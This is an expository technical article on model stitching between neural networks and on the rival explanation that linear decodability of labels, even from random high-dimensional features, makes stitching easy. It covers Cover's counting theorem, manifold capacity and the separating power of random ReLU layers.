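# Linear decodability of random high-dimensional features as an explanation of easy model stitching

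## What model stitching is and what its success is taken to show

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds a score for each class. The list a layer produces for an image, with one number per unit, is the network's representation of that image at that layer. Training does not determine what each number stands for. Two networks that learn from the same photographs but start from different random weights can end up equally accurate even though unit 40 in one has nothing to do with unit 40 in the other. Checking whether the two represent photographs in the same way therefore requires comparing vectors whose coordinates do not correspond.

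Model stitching is a method for comparing the representations of two neural networks. A researcher cuts both networks at some layer, keeps the first layers of one and the last layers of the other, and joins them with a small trainable map called the stitch. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) call the network that supplies the first layers the sender and the other one the receiver. If the hybrid classifies about as well as the receiver did on its own, researchers may conclude that the two networks learned much the same representation. But stitching could also succeed when the networks have no code in common. A representation with hundreds or thousands of dimensions may hold the class labels in a form that a linear map can pick out, even if its features are random, and a trained stitch could then pass this label information to the receiver's layers.

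### How researchers build and fit a stitch

Write h for the sender's first layers, which turn an input x into a representation h(x). The receiver splits into its own first layers g and its remaining layers t, the tail, so the intact receiver computes t(g(x)). A linear stitch s multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b. The stitched model is

F = t ∘ s ∘ h, or written out, F(x) = t(W·h(x) + b).

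Training changes only W and b, while h and t stay frozen. In a convolutional network, a representation is a grid of image positions, each with a set of channel values. The stitch is then usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same W to the channel values at every position, so it can mix channels but cannot move information between positions.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguish two ways of choosing W and b. Task-loss matching trains the stitch to make the final output correct. It minimises the average, over training examples, of

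ℓ( t(W·h(xᵢ) + b), yᵢ ),

where yᵢ is the true label and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives the right class a lower probability. The error signal runs back through the frozen tail to the stitch. In a variant, yᵢ is the receiver's own output for xᵢ, so that the stitch learns to imitate the receiver. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the two versions gave highly correlated results, though Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, report that they can behave differently.

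Direct matching ignores both the labels and the tail. It minimises the average of

‖ W·h(xᵢ) + b − g(xᵢ) ‖²,

the squared distance between what the stitch delivers and what the receiver's own first layers would have delivered. This is ordinary least squares. Put the sender's representations of the training inputs in the rows of a matrix H and the receiver's in the rows of G, leave b aside, and the best linear map from H to G is H⁺G, where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H.

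Direct matching is much stricter than task-loss matching. It penalises a mismatch in a direction that doesn't affect the tail's output as much as one that changes the predicted class. Task-loss matching accepts any activations that lead to the right output, even ones the receiver would never produce itself, and *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) is one of several papers to question the method on such grounds. Athanasiadis and colleagues call direct matching overly penalising and task-loss matching overly forgiving. When Csiszárik and colleagues stitched networks that differed only in their starting weights, task-loss matching recovered nearly all the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, while direct matching by least squares did clearly worse and collapsed at several layers. The well-known claims of easy stitching come from task-loss matching.

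The usual measure of success is the stitching penalty, which is the stitched model's test error minus the intact receiver's. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) introduced the term in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* and like the measure because its units are easy to interpret. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a penalty of 3% means that replacing the receiver's first layers with the sender's lowers accuracy by three percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that the receiver is at least as accurate with the sender's layers as with its own.

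The penalty depends on the stitch as well as on the two networks. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined layer 2 of DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, two large image models with different training data and objectives, and tested the result on a satellite-image task. Training a randomly initialized stitch on the task loss alone gave 25.1% accuracy. When they first trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's final features and then trained it on the task loss, the same frozen networks reached 51.7%. Their stitch was a small two-layer network, which is more flexible than a linear one, but a linear stitch can also fail because it was poorly trained, so a high penalty is weak evidence that two representations differ. A stitch can also raise accuracy by itself. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched a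 network to itself and its accuracy rose. Mai and colleagues control for this by inserting the same trainable module into each network alone and comparing the results with the stitched model.

### Linear separability, decodability and probes

Red and blue points on a sheet of paper are linearly separable if a straight line can be drawn with all the red points on one side and all the blue points on the other. If the blue points form a ring around a clump of red ones, no straight line can separate them, although a circle could. In three dimensions, a plane takes the place of the line. In more dimensions, a hyperplane does, which is the set of points z for which w·z + b = 0, with w and b fixed. The sign of w·z + b determines which side a point is on.

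Separability is a property of a fixed set of labelled points, and it can hold however the points are labelled. For example, a straight line can separate any three points in a plane that are not all on one line, however they are coloured red and blue, so separating them does not help predict where a fourth red point will be. Linear decodability is more demanding because it involves new inputs. A variable is linearly decodable from a representation if a linear function of the representation predicts it well on inputs that were not used to fit the function. The variable may be the class label or something else, such as the colour of the background or the angle of an object.

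The standard way to measure this is with a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). One freezes the network, trains a classifier of the form softmax(Wz + b) on the representation z at some layer (softmax turns scores into probabilities), and records the classifier's error on held-out inputs. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. Probe error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

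This is because the later layers put the information into a more convenient format. They cannot add information, since no layer can hold more information about the image than the layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone standing near the lion.

A probe and a stitch are both linear maps trained on a frozen representation. The probe's output is the answer, whereas the stitch's output passes through the receiver's nonlinear tail. Bansal and colleagues consider this an advantage of stitching. Early layers have low linear separability, so a probe undervalues them, but the tail can still use the information they contain.

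### From low penalties to similar representations

Stitching began with Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They called two representations h and g equivalent if some map approximately turns h(x) into g(x) for every input x. They also saw that this definition is almost trivial if any map is allowed, because when h loses no information, a map can always undo h and then apply g. The useful question is therefore whether a *simple* map is enough, which is why the stitch is linear.

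Their receiver was AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The senders had similar but not identical structures. One had learned from ImageNet, one from Places (a collection of photographs of scenes) and one from a mixture of the two. Without a stitch the hybrids failed completely, with an error above 99%. With a trained stitch they gave these errors on ImageNet, against 43% for the intact AlexNet:

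| Cut after | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Convolution 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Convolution 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Convolution 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Convolution 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first several layers of such networks are "interchangeable, and hence equivalent", and that deeper layers are more specific to their task.

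Bansal and colleagues turned this into a broader claim about what training produces. They described two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own internal representations, incompatible with those of other networks. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel about happy families being alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Only the second scenario gives a reason to expect that the first layers of one good network can be plugged into another, and Bansal and colleagues found that this works under a wide range of conditions.

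The first experiments stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their random initialization. The networks, trained on CIFAR-10, were residual networks of several widths and depths, a plain five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, and each pair was stitched at many layers. The stitched models performed within about 3% of the originals, and networks trained on separate halves of the data gave a similar result. A harder test paired networks trained on ImageNet with ordinary supervision with networks trained by self-supervised methods, which learn their features without labels and add only a simple classifier at the end. These pairs could also be stitched at every layer tried, with performance within about 5% of the originals.

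Poor labels did surprisingly little harm to the early layers. Bansal and colleagues trained some senders only to tell animals from objects, and others on labels of which 10%, 50% or 100% were random. The first half of these senders' layers still worked as well in a normal CIFAR-10 receiver as the receiver's own layers did, except when all the labels were random. Better senders also improved weaker receivers. A sender trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a receiver trained on 10,000, and senders that were wider or trained for longer helped in the same way. Plugging a narrow network into a wide one did not help.

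From these results, Bansal and colleagues inferred that independently trained networks have essentially equivalent internals, and they held that networks with very different internals would fail to stitch. The measurements are solid enough, but the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives a general reason for caution about the inference, because two models that behave alike may still have dissimilar representations. The findings about better senders do not settle the question either, since a sender trained on more data would presumably also make the labels easier to read.

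*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026), which applies stitching to self-driving systems, still follows the older reading and describes the method as exploiting the similarity of internal representations. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) instead holds that successful stitching does not establish that two representations contain the same information.

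### Four grades of shared code

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "similar". Here, two networks share a code if their representations correspond in some way beyond giving the same labels under a linear readout. That correspondence can be close or loose.

The strictest standard is *the same units*. Each unit in one network has an identical counterpart in the other, and only the order differs, so G = HP for some matrix P that reorders columns. Csiszárik and colleagues note earlier work showing that reordering alone cannot match ordinary pairs of networks.

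A looser relation is *the same geometry*, where G = HQ and Q is a rotation or reflection, possibly with an overall change of scale. Individual units no longer correspond, but images that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other, and the angles match too. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity measure should ignore these changes but not the stretching of some directions relative to others, because such stretching changes how a network learns.

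Another claim is that the two networks have *the same decodable variables*. If G = HM for any invertible matrix M, then a linear readout w that works on G can be rewritten for H, because Gw = H(Mw). Any variable that can be read linearly from one network can therefore be read linearly from the other. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this equivalence can be trivial. Once a layer has at least as many units as there are test images, and the images' representations are linearly independent, any two such representations are equivalent in this sense, and every measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives them the same score. A weaker version of the claim requires only that the same short list of variables be decodable from both networks. If the list contains only the class labels, the networks do not have a shared code.

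The last grade is *the same input information used*, meaning that both networks base their decisions on the same cues in the image. Smith and colleagues argue that similarity should mean this. They consider two bird classifiers different models if one relies on shape and the other on plumage, no matter how well their answers agree.

Smith and colleagues built a set of coloured digits that shows how the same label can be decoded from two networks that use different cues. Every 0 has a red background, every 1 a green one, and each of the other digits has its own colour. They trained one network to name the digit on images with random backgrounds, so it could use only shape, and another to name the colour on images with random digits. Both score above 98% on the matched set, where shape and colour always agree, so the label can be decoded from either network. But given a 1 on a red background,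 the shape network should answer 1 and the colour network 0. A stitch trained on the matched set did not reveal this difference. With the colour network as sender and the shape network as receiver, the hybrid was more accurate than the receiver alone at all five positions tried.

Smith and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the colour network may carry shape information it never uses, which the stitch may simply have passed on. This is quite plausible. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that colour can be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer of even an untrained AlexNet, and that in one dataset a linear readout got shape and texture right more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. But this only widens the gap between what one can decode from a network and what the network uses. The same gap affects other measures. *Representation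 Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hayne and colleagues in which common similarity scores tracked linearly decodable information more closely than the information the network relied on.

### The rival explanation, premise by premise

Pieces of the rival explanation have been around for a few years. Hernandez and colleagues found that late layers of a small residual network stitch well into much earlier layers of another, and remarked that this is what one would expect if late layers keep only class information and the stitch merely passes it on. Smith and colleagues suspect that stitching mostly responds to how well a representation clusters by class. In full, the argument runs like this:

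1. In a representation with many nonlinear features, a hyperplane can usually divide the training inputs by label.
2. The features need not come from training. Units with random incoming weights supply them too.
3. The dividing function also predicts the labels of new inputs, so the labels are linearly decodable and not merely separable.
4. For each class, the receiver's tail turns some pattern of activations at the joined layer into the right output.
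5. A linear stitch can read the label from the sender's representation and write a suitable pattern for the receiver.
6. Task-loss matching finds such a stitch, because its objective rewards the right output and nothing else.
7. Therefore a stitch succeeds, whether or not the two networks have a shared code.

Theorems support premises 1 and 2, under conditions on the number of dimensions and the arrangement of the data. Premise 3, prediction on new inputs, depends on the task and has to be measured, since no theorem can guarantee that arbitrary labels are predictable. Premise 4 holds for any accurate receiver, because its own first layers produce such patterns. Premise 5 is largely algebra. Premise 6 has to be tested empirically, as the failed fits of Mai and colleagues show. If all the premises hold, a low penalty is evidence neither for nor against a shared code.

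The argument looks weakest at early layers. Alain and Bengio's linear probe was still wrong 94% of the time after the first block of ResNet-50, yet Bansal and colleagues stitched networks of the same design at early layers with little loss. A stitch at that depth cannot be reading off the class, so it must pass richer information to the receiver's tail. Bansal and colleagues also report that an untrained sender stitches badly into a trained receiver, especially at late layers, which counts against the idea that random features are enough.

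## Why many dimensions make labels linearly separable: Cover's counting theorem

The first premise of the rival explanation is that a hyperplane can usually divide the training inputs by label. The classic result behind this premise is a counting theorem from the 1960s. It gives the exact number of ways a hyperplane can split a set of points, and so the chance that some hyperplane fits a random labelling. The theorem supports the premise when the representation has at least about half as many dimensions as there are training examples. Stitching experiments usually have far fewer dimensions than that, so something else has to make the labels separable.

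### Dichotomies and general position

Each of N points in d-dimensional space can be labelled + or −, so there are 2^N possible labellings, called dichotomies. A hyperplane through the origin with normal vector w realises a dichotomy if w·x is positive for every + point x and negative for every − point x. Hyperplanes that miss the origin need no separate treatment, because appending a constant 1 to every point turns w·x + b into an inner product in d + 1 dimensions.

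The points are in general position if every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent. In the plane, this means no two points lie on the same line through the origin. Points drawn at random satisfy the condition with probability one, as long as each hyperplane through the origin has probability zero of containing a point.

For points in general position, Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, gives the number of dichotomies that a hyperplane through the origin can realise:

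C(N,d) = 2·Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(N−1, k).

Here binom(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. The count depends only on N and d, so moving the points doesn't change it as long as they stay in general position. An earlier technical report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), credits the formula to several previous authors and traces their proof to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

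### Adding one point at a time

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a one-page proof that adds points one by one. C(N,d) is the number of dichotomies of the first N points that hyperplanes can realise. When we add a new point, we take one of those dichotomies and consider all the hyperplanes that realise it.

If one of the hyperplanes that realise an old dichotomy passes through the new point, tilting it slightly one way puts the new point on the + side, and tilting it the other way puts it on the − side. The old points stay on the same sides as before, so the old dichotomy produces two new ones. If none of these hyperplanes passes through the new point, they all leave it on the same side, and the old dichotomy produces only one. Hence C(N+1,d) equals C(N,d) plus the number of old dichotomies that a hyperplane through the new point can realise.

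That extra number is also a value of C. If the hyperplane contains the new point, w must be perpendicular to it, which leaves w only d − 1 dimensions to vary in. Only the shadows of the old points in those d − 1 dimensions affect the sign of w·x, so the number is C(N,d−1), and

C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d−1).

The recursion starts from C(1,d) = 2, because a single point can take either label, and C(N,0) = 0. It is the same rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and applying it N − 1 times gives the sum of binomial coefficients above.

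We can check the count on the four corners of a square. A bias term adds one dimension, so points in the plane count as three-dimensional. Lines can realise all 8 labellings of the first three corners. Seen from the fourth corner, these three lie in a row, with the diagonally opposite corner in the middle. A line through the fourth corner cannot separate the middle corner from both ends, so such lines realise only 6 of the 8 labellings. The total is 8 + 6 = 14 of the 16 possible labellings of all four corners.

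The two missing labellings give one label to one diagonal pair of corners and the other label to the other pair. If the corners have coordinates 0 and 1, one of them is XOR ("exclusive or"), which labels a corner + when exactly one of its coordinates is 1. No line can separate the two pairs, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the line. If the fourth point were inside the triangle formed by the other three, the count would still be 14, but the missing labellings would be the two that give the inner point one label and the outer three the other.

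### The threshold at twice the dimension

Dividing the count by 2^N gives the fraction of labellings that are separable:

C(N,d)/2^N = Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(N−1, k) / 2^(N−1).

The right-hand side is the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N ≤ d, there are at most d − 1 tosses, so the fraction is 1 and a hyperplane can realise every labelling. When N = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of the two sides comes up d − 1 times or fewer. That side is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the fraction is one half.

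Beyond that point it falls quickly. For a representation with 512 dimensions, the limit is 511 heads:

| Points N | Expected heads | Separable labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 512 or fewer | at most 255.5 | 100% |
| 950 | 474.5 | about 99% |
| 1,024 | 511.5 | exactly 50% |
| 1,100 | 549.5 | about 1% |
| 50,000 | 24,999.5 | practically zero (less than 1 in 10^13,000) |

The drop is steep because the number of heads typically differs from its average by only about √N/2. In relative terms, the transition narrows as the dimension grows. Cover proposed 2d as the natural "separating capacity" and gave it a second interpretation. If we add randomly labelled points one at a time until no hyperplane separates them by label, the largest number that can be separated has the same distribution as the number of coin tosses it takes to get d heads, which is 2d on average. This confirmed a conjecture by J. Koford,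 whose experiments with threshold units had suggested a capacity of two patterns per adjustable weight.

### Curved boundaries and network features

The theorem also covers curved boundaries. If we replace each input x by d fixed measurements, φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φ_d(x)), the separating surface w·φ(x) = 0 may be curved in the original space, but it is a hyperplane in the space of measurements. If the measured points are in general position there, the count is again C(N,d) and the capacity 2d, where d is now the number of adjustable parameters.

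Separating a clump of red points from a ring of blue points around it requires a circle, which can be written as a linear equation in the four measurements 1, x, y and x² + y². XOR also needs only one measurement beyond 1, x and y, namely the product xy. With these four measurements, the corners of the square become four linearly independent vectors in four dimensions, so all 16 labellings are linearly separable. For instance, x + y − 2xy − ½ is positive at exactly the two corners that XOR labels +.

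A frozen network layer is also a fixed list of measurements, and a linear probe fits a hyperplane in the space they define. The proof requires only that the measurements give linearly independent vectors. They don't have to be trained or related to the labels, so the argument can also apply to random features.

The d in the formula should count the dimensions that the data occupy, which may be fewer than the units in the layer. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) drops the assumption of general position. Let r be the number of dimensions that the feature vectors span, and let s be the largest number such that any s of the vectors are linearly independent. When 1 ≤ s < r, the number of separable dichotomies lies between C(N,s) and C(N,r).

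Häberle and Bölcskei also redefine the capacity as the largest N for which at least half of all labellings are separable for almost every choice of N points from the data. This capacity equals twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any non-negligible part of the data. If each input activates only 20 of a layer's 512 units, and any 20 may be active together, the capacity is 40 rather than 1,024, because all the points might share the same 20 active units. This is a strict standard, and a typical sample would do better. Curvature can raise the capacity, because a curved surface with few intrinsic dimensions can extend through many dimensions of the surrounding space.

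### Fitting labels and predicting them

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Suppose that a layer represents them with 512 features, and that a hyperplane in this space separates the cars from everything else. The high dimension doesn't explain this, as the last row of the table shows. With nearly a hundred points per dimension, hardly any labellings are separable. The car labelling could be one of the around 2^4,100 that are, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Allowing some mistakes doesn't help much, because even the best hyperplane would match random labels only slightly more often than chance.

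ImageNet has more than a million training photographs, and the last layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, has 1,024 units. At these sizes, a linear readout can work well only if the labels and features are related in a way that random labels and features are not. The counting theorem doesn't show whether this relation comes from training or is already present in the images and survives any reasonable set of features.

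When the dimensions outnumber the examples, the guarantee holds but is worth little, because it covers shuffled labels as well as correct ones. Cover also studied how far a fit to the training labels settles the label of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes both fit the training labels but disagree about the new point. These are exactly the cases in which a hyperplane that fits the old points can pass through the new one, and the recursion has already counted them. For hyperplanes through the origin, and a labelling drawn at random from the separable ones, the probability of ambiguity is

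C(N,d−1) / C(N,d).

With 512 dimensions, the probability that a new point's label is ambiguous is almost 1 for 512 training points and still about 95% for 1,024. At 1,100 points, where only 1% of labellings are separable, it is about 85%. For large d and more than 2d points, the probability approaches 1/(N/d − 1), so it is about 11% with ten points per dimension. Cover found the intuition that a large training set settles how a threshold unit will respond to new patterns "misleading in the case of random assignments". In the abstract of his 1965 paper, he states that ambiguity is likely unless the number of training patterns exceeds the capacity.

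When a new point is ambiguous, the training algorithm still settles on one hyperplane, often near the middle of the gap between the two classes, and this may classify the point correctly. When the training labels force an answer, that answer can still be wrong. If the new label is a coin toss, the forced answer is wrong half the time. Cover set aside the effect of training algorithms and what he called "bunching according to category". For real images the bunching is probably the more important omission, because it can make separable labels predictable.

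### When the points form clusters

If 50,000 points are scattered closely around ten centres, they will normally still be in general position, so the theorem gives the same tiny fraction of separable labellings as before. But clustering changes which labellings are of interest. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) defines data as structured when only some dichotomies are admissible, for instance those that give every member of a group the same label. Ten clusters have 2^10 = 1,024 labellings of this kind, compared with 2^50,000 for the individual points. In 512 dimensions, a hyperplane can realise any of the 1,024 if the clusters are tight enough and their centres are linearly independent.

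The algebra is short. Put the K centres in the rows of a matrix M and the desired outputs in a vector t. If the rows are linearly independent, then

w = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹t

satisfies Mw = t exactly, whatever t contains. An example that lies at a displacement e from centre k gets the output t_k + w·e, which misses the target by at most ‖w‖·‖e‖. With targets of +1 and −1, the sign is correct whenever ‖e‖ < 1/‖w‖. Ten perpendicular centres at distance 1 from the origin give ‖w‖ = √10, so every labelling of the clusters is separable if their radius is below about 0.32. Centres that point in nearly the same direction can require a much longer w, and the clusters then have to be tighter.

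This calculation does not depend on the number of examples. Ten tight clusters behave like ten points, whether they contain fifty images or fifty million. If the targets are vectors, a matrix replaces w, and one linear map can send K independent centres to any K chosen patterns of activation. When new images fall in the same cluster as the training images of their class, they get nearly the same output, so the label is linearly decodable as well as separable.

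This argument depends on the clusters matching the classes. One stitching experiment arranges this artificially by using clustered random noise. But Alain and Bengio's probe failed almost completely on raw pixels, so photographs of one class do not form a tight cluster away from the others in pixel space.

Looser groups fall somewhere between tight clusters and unrelated points. Rotondo and colleagues worked this out for pairs of points that must share a label. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two partners, and let Ψ be the probability that a random hyperplane through the origin leaves them on the same side:

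Ψ = (2/π)·arctan √((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)).

They add pairs one at a time, as in the original proof, and average over the random orientations of the pairs. In high dimensions, the capacity is about 2/(3 − 2Ψ) pairs per dimension. It is 2 when the partners coincide, as for single points, about 1.55 at ρ = 0.9, and 1 when the partners are perpendicular. In simulations with a trained linear classifier, the formula was already accurate to within 1% in five dimensions. A similar formula holds for groups of any size and also gives 2 when all the members coincide.

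### Capacity for whole object manifolds

When a dog turns, comes closer or is lit differently, its representation changes continuously, and the set of all the resulting vectors is the dog's object manifold. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) analysed the linear separation of line segments and other simple shapes. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, extended the theory to manifolds of any shape. They assign a random label to each of P manifolds and look for the largest ratio P/d at which a hyperplane can still put every manifold entirely on the side given by its label.

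The capacity for real manifolds, which have finite size, lies between two extremes. If the manifolds shrink to points, the capacity is Cover's value of 2. If each grows to fill a flat subspace of D dimensions, the hyperplane has to be parallel to all of those subspaces. This uses up PD dimensions and leaves d − PD, in which each manifold projects to a single point. The number of separable labellings is then C(P, d − PD), and the capacity is 2/(1 + 2D).

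This bound is generous when there are few classes. Take ten classes in 512 dimensions, and let each extend without limit in a 50-dimensional subspace. That leaves twelve dimensions for ten points, so all 1,024 labellings of the classes are separable. But with 51-dimensional subspaces, only two dimensions remain, and only 20 labellings are separable.

For manifolds of finite size, Chung and colleagues found that two numbers are nearly enough to determine the capacity when the manifold dimension is about five or more. One is an effective radius R, measured relative to the distance of the manifold's centre from the origin. The other is an effective dimension D. Both are averages over the points of the manifold that matter most for placing the hyperplane, so directions in which the manifold hardly extends contribute little. The capacity is approximately

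α₀( R√D / √(1 + R²) ),

where α₀(κ) is the capacity for random points that must all keep a distance of at least κ, the margin, from the hyperplane. In other words, a manifold acts like a single point with a protective zone around it. For round manifolds with D = 25 in a 512-dimensional representation, the theory gives:

| Radius R | Capacity per dimension | Objects in 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
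| 0 (single points) | 2 | 1,024 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | about 270 |
| 1 | 0.07 | about 38 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | about 20 |

Capacity starts to fall noticeably when R is around 1/√D, so a manifold with many dimensions has to be small to be easily separable. Chung and colleagues illustrated this with one ImageNet class in the last layer of GoogLeNet. Its images varied in all 1,023 available directions, but mostly in a few of them, and the effective dimension was only about 15 when the manifold was small. They modeled the manifold as an ellipsoid with the measured proportions, placed at random positions. When they enlarged the ellipsoid, its effective dimension rose sharply and the capacity fell sharply. Because the model used random positions, this result shows how realistic shapes behave but does not measure how separable GoogLeNet's actual classes are.

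The theory's main weakness as a guide to real representations is its assumption that manifolds are placed at random. Cats and dogs look alike, so their manifolds probably lie close together and extend in similar directions. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) lists the correlation between manifolds, along with their radius and dimension, among the factors that affect separability. Unequal labels, by contrast, make separation easier, so picking out one class from a thousand is easier than splitting the thousand in half at random. For points, the capacity grows roughly as 1/(f·|log f|) when only a small fraction f are positive. Chung and colleagues found that manifolds keep this advantage only if f·R² is small.

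Later work measures capacity on a particular network's representations, without assuming random placement. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) describes projecting the data onto random subspaces of fewer and fewer dimensions and checking how often a hyperplane can still separate a class from the rest. If P classes need D* dimensions, the capacity is P/D*. Ten classes that remain separable down to 20 random dimensions have a capacity of 0.5. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio and calls the number of dimensions needed the critical dimension. Applied to a sender, the measure would show how many more dimensions a layer has than a readout of its classes needs. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the theory from labels to continuous quantities, which is relevant to early layers, where a stitch has to pass on more than the class.

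*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that class manifolds in trained vision models become easier to separate with each layer. An untrained layer has not learned to separate the classes, so how well a linear readout can separate its outputs depends on how its random weights change the distances within and between classes.

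## How an untrained random layer separates classes

A random layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where the entries of W and b are random. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Only this nonlinear step can make linearly inseparable classes separable, because multiplying by W cannot, however many rows W has. Suppose a hyperplane separated the outputs Wx, so that a·(Wx) + c was positive for one class and negative for the other. Since a·(Wx) = (Wᵀa)·x, a hyperplane with normal vector Wᵀa would already separate the inputs.

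ReLU alone isn't enough to separate the classes linearly either. In the XOR problem, with the corners of the square now at (±1, ±1), one class has two equal signs and the other has two opposite signs. Applying ReLU to each coordinate moves the four corners to (1,1), (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), which form a smaller square with the same labels. In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2025) point out that neither a linear map nor an activation function alone is generally enough to separate whole lines through the origin.

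Mixing the coordinates first and then applying ReLU solves the problem with two units:

| Corner | Signs | ReLU(x₁+x₂) | ReLU(−x₁−x₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | equal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | equal | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | opposite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | opposite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear readout that adds the two outputs and subtracts 1 is positive for one class and negative for the other. The sum equals |x₁ + x₂|, so the units in effect fold the square along the diagonal that joins the "opposite" corners, which puts the other two corners on the same side.

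### From chosen weights to random ones

By chance, a wide untrained layer will contain some units that suit the labels. For XOR, two suitable units are enough. Consider a ReLU unit with no bias whose weight vector points within 26.5° of (1,1). If its output is scaled to 1 at that corner, it is 0 at (−1,−1) and less than ½ at the two "opposite" corners, because the tangent of 26.5° is just under ½. A second unit that points within 26.5° of (−1,−1) does the same for that corner. The two scaled outputs add up to 1 for the "equal" class and to less than 1 for the other, so a threshold separates the classes.

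A random direction falls within 26.5° of a given corner about 15% of the time. A layer of D units therefore has at most about a 2 × 0.85^D chance of lacking a suitable unit for at least one of the two corners. With 34 units, that chance is below 1%. The readout can give the remaining units zero weight, so widening a random layer never destroys separability.

Each unit corresponds to a hyperplane w·x + b = 0 in the input space. The unit's output is zero on one side and grows with the distance from the hyperplane on the other. Without biases, all the hyperplanes pass through the origin, and the inputs x, 2x and 3x produce the outputs Φ(x), 2Φ(x) and 3Φ(x). These outputs lie in the same order on a line, so no linear readout can separate the middle one from the other two. Theorems about random ReLU layers therefore usually assume that each unit has a random bias, drawn uniformly between −λ and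 λ, with λ large enough for the hyperplanes to reach all the data.

### Two random layers

Cover's theorem counts the labellings of a finite sample. In *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) instead asked when a random network makes two entire classes linearly separable, including their unsampled members. The classes are bounded sets, possibly infinite, and points from different classes are at least a distance δ apart. The boundary between the classes can otherwise have any shape. They proved that two successive random ReLU layers with Gaussian weights make any such classes linearly separable with high probability if the layers are wide enough.

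The idea is easiest to see for two finite classes, A and B. For any point p in A and q in B, the probability that a random hyperplane separates them with p on its zero side is at least of order δ/λ. A moderately wide layer will contain a unit with such a hyperplane for every pair. For a given p, the sum of the outputs of all the units that are zero at p is positive at every point of B, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so cannot cancel. After the first layer, each point of A therefore has its own hyperplane separating it from all of B. Dirksen and colleagues picture B as a planet and the points of A as satellites around it.

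The second layer draws random hyperplanes in this new space. Occasionally, one passes between a satellite and the planet, and its unit is positive at that satellite and zero on all of B. Once every satellite has at least one such unit, the readout only has to add these units, because their sum is positive on A and zero on B.

For infinite classes, the proof covers each class with balls. A random ReLU layer roughly preserves the distances between nearby points, so the points in a small ball stay close to its centre and the argument for points also works for balls. Only the balls near the other class have to be small. A few large balls can cover the rest, which keeps the total number down.

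The width of the first layer grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs of pieces, times a factor of (λ/δ)⁸. The second layer has to be much wider because a random hyperplane rarely separates a satellite from an entire class. Its width includes a factor exponential in 1/δ⁸. Dirksen and colleagues expect that others can improve this dependence, and they note that other constructions fit arbitrary labels with a number of units roughly proportional to the number of points.

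### Why the number of input coordinates matters little

A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values. If all such images lay in a 20-dimensional subspace, a unit's response w·x would depend only on the part of w inside that subspace. For Gaussian weights, this part is a 20-dimensional Gaussian vector regardless of the number of pixels, so the layer would behave exactly as it does on 20-dimensional inputs. Xu and colleagues cite estimates that the intrinsic dimension of several common image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, is at most about 40.

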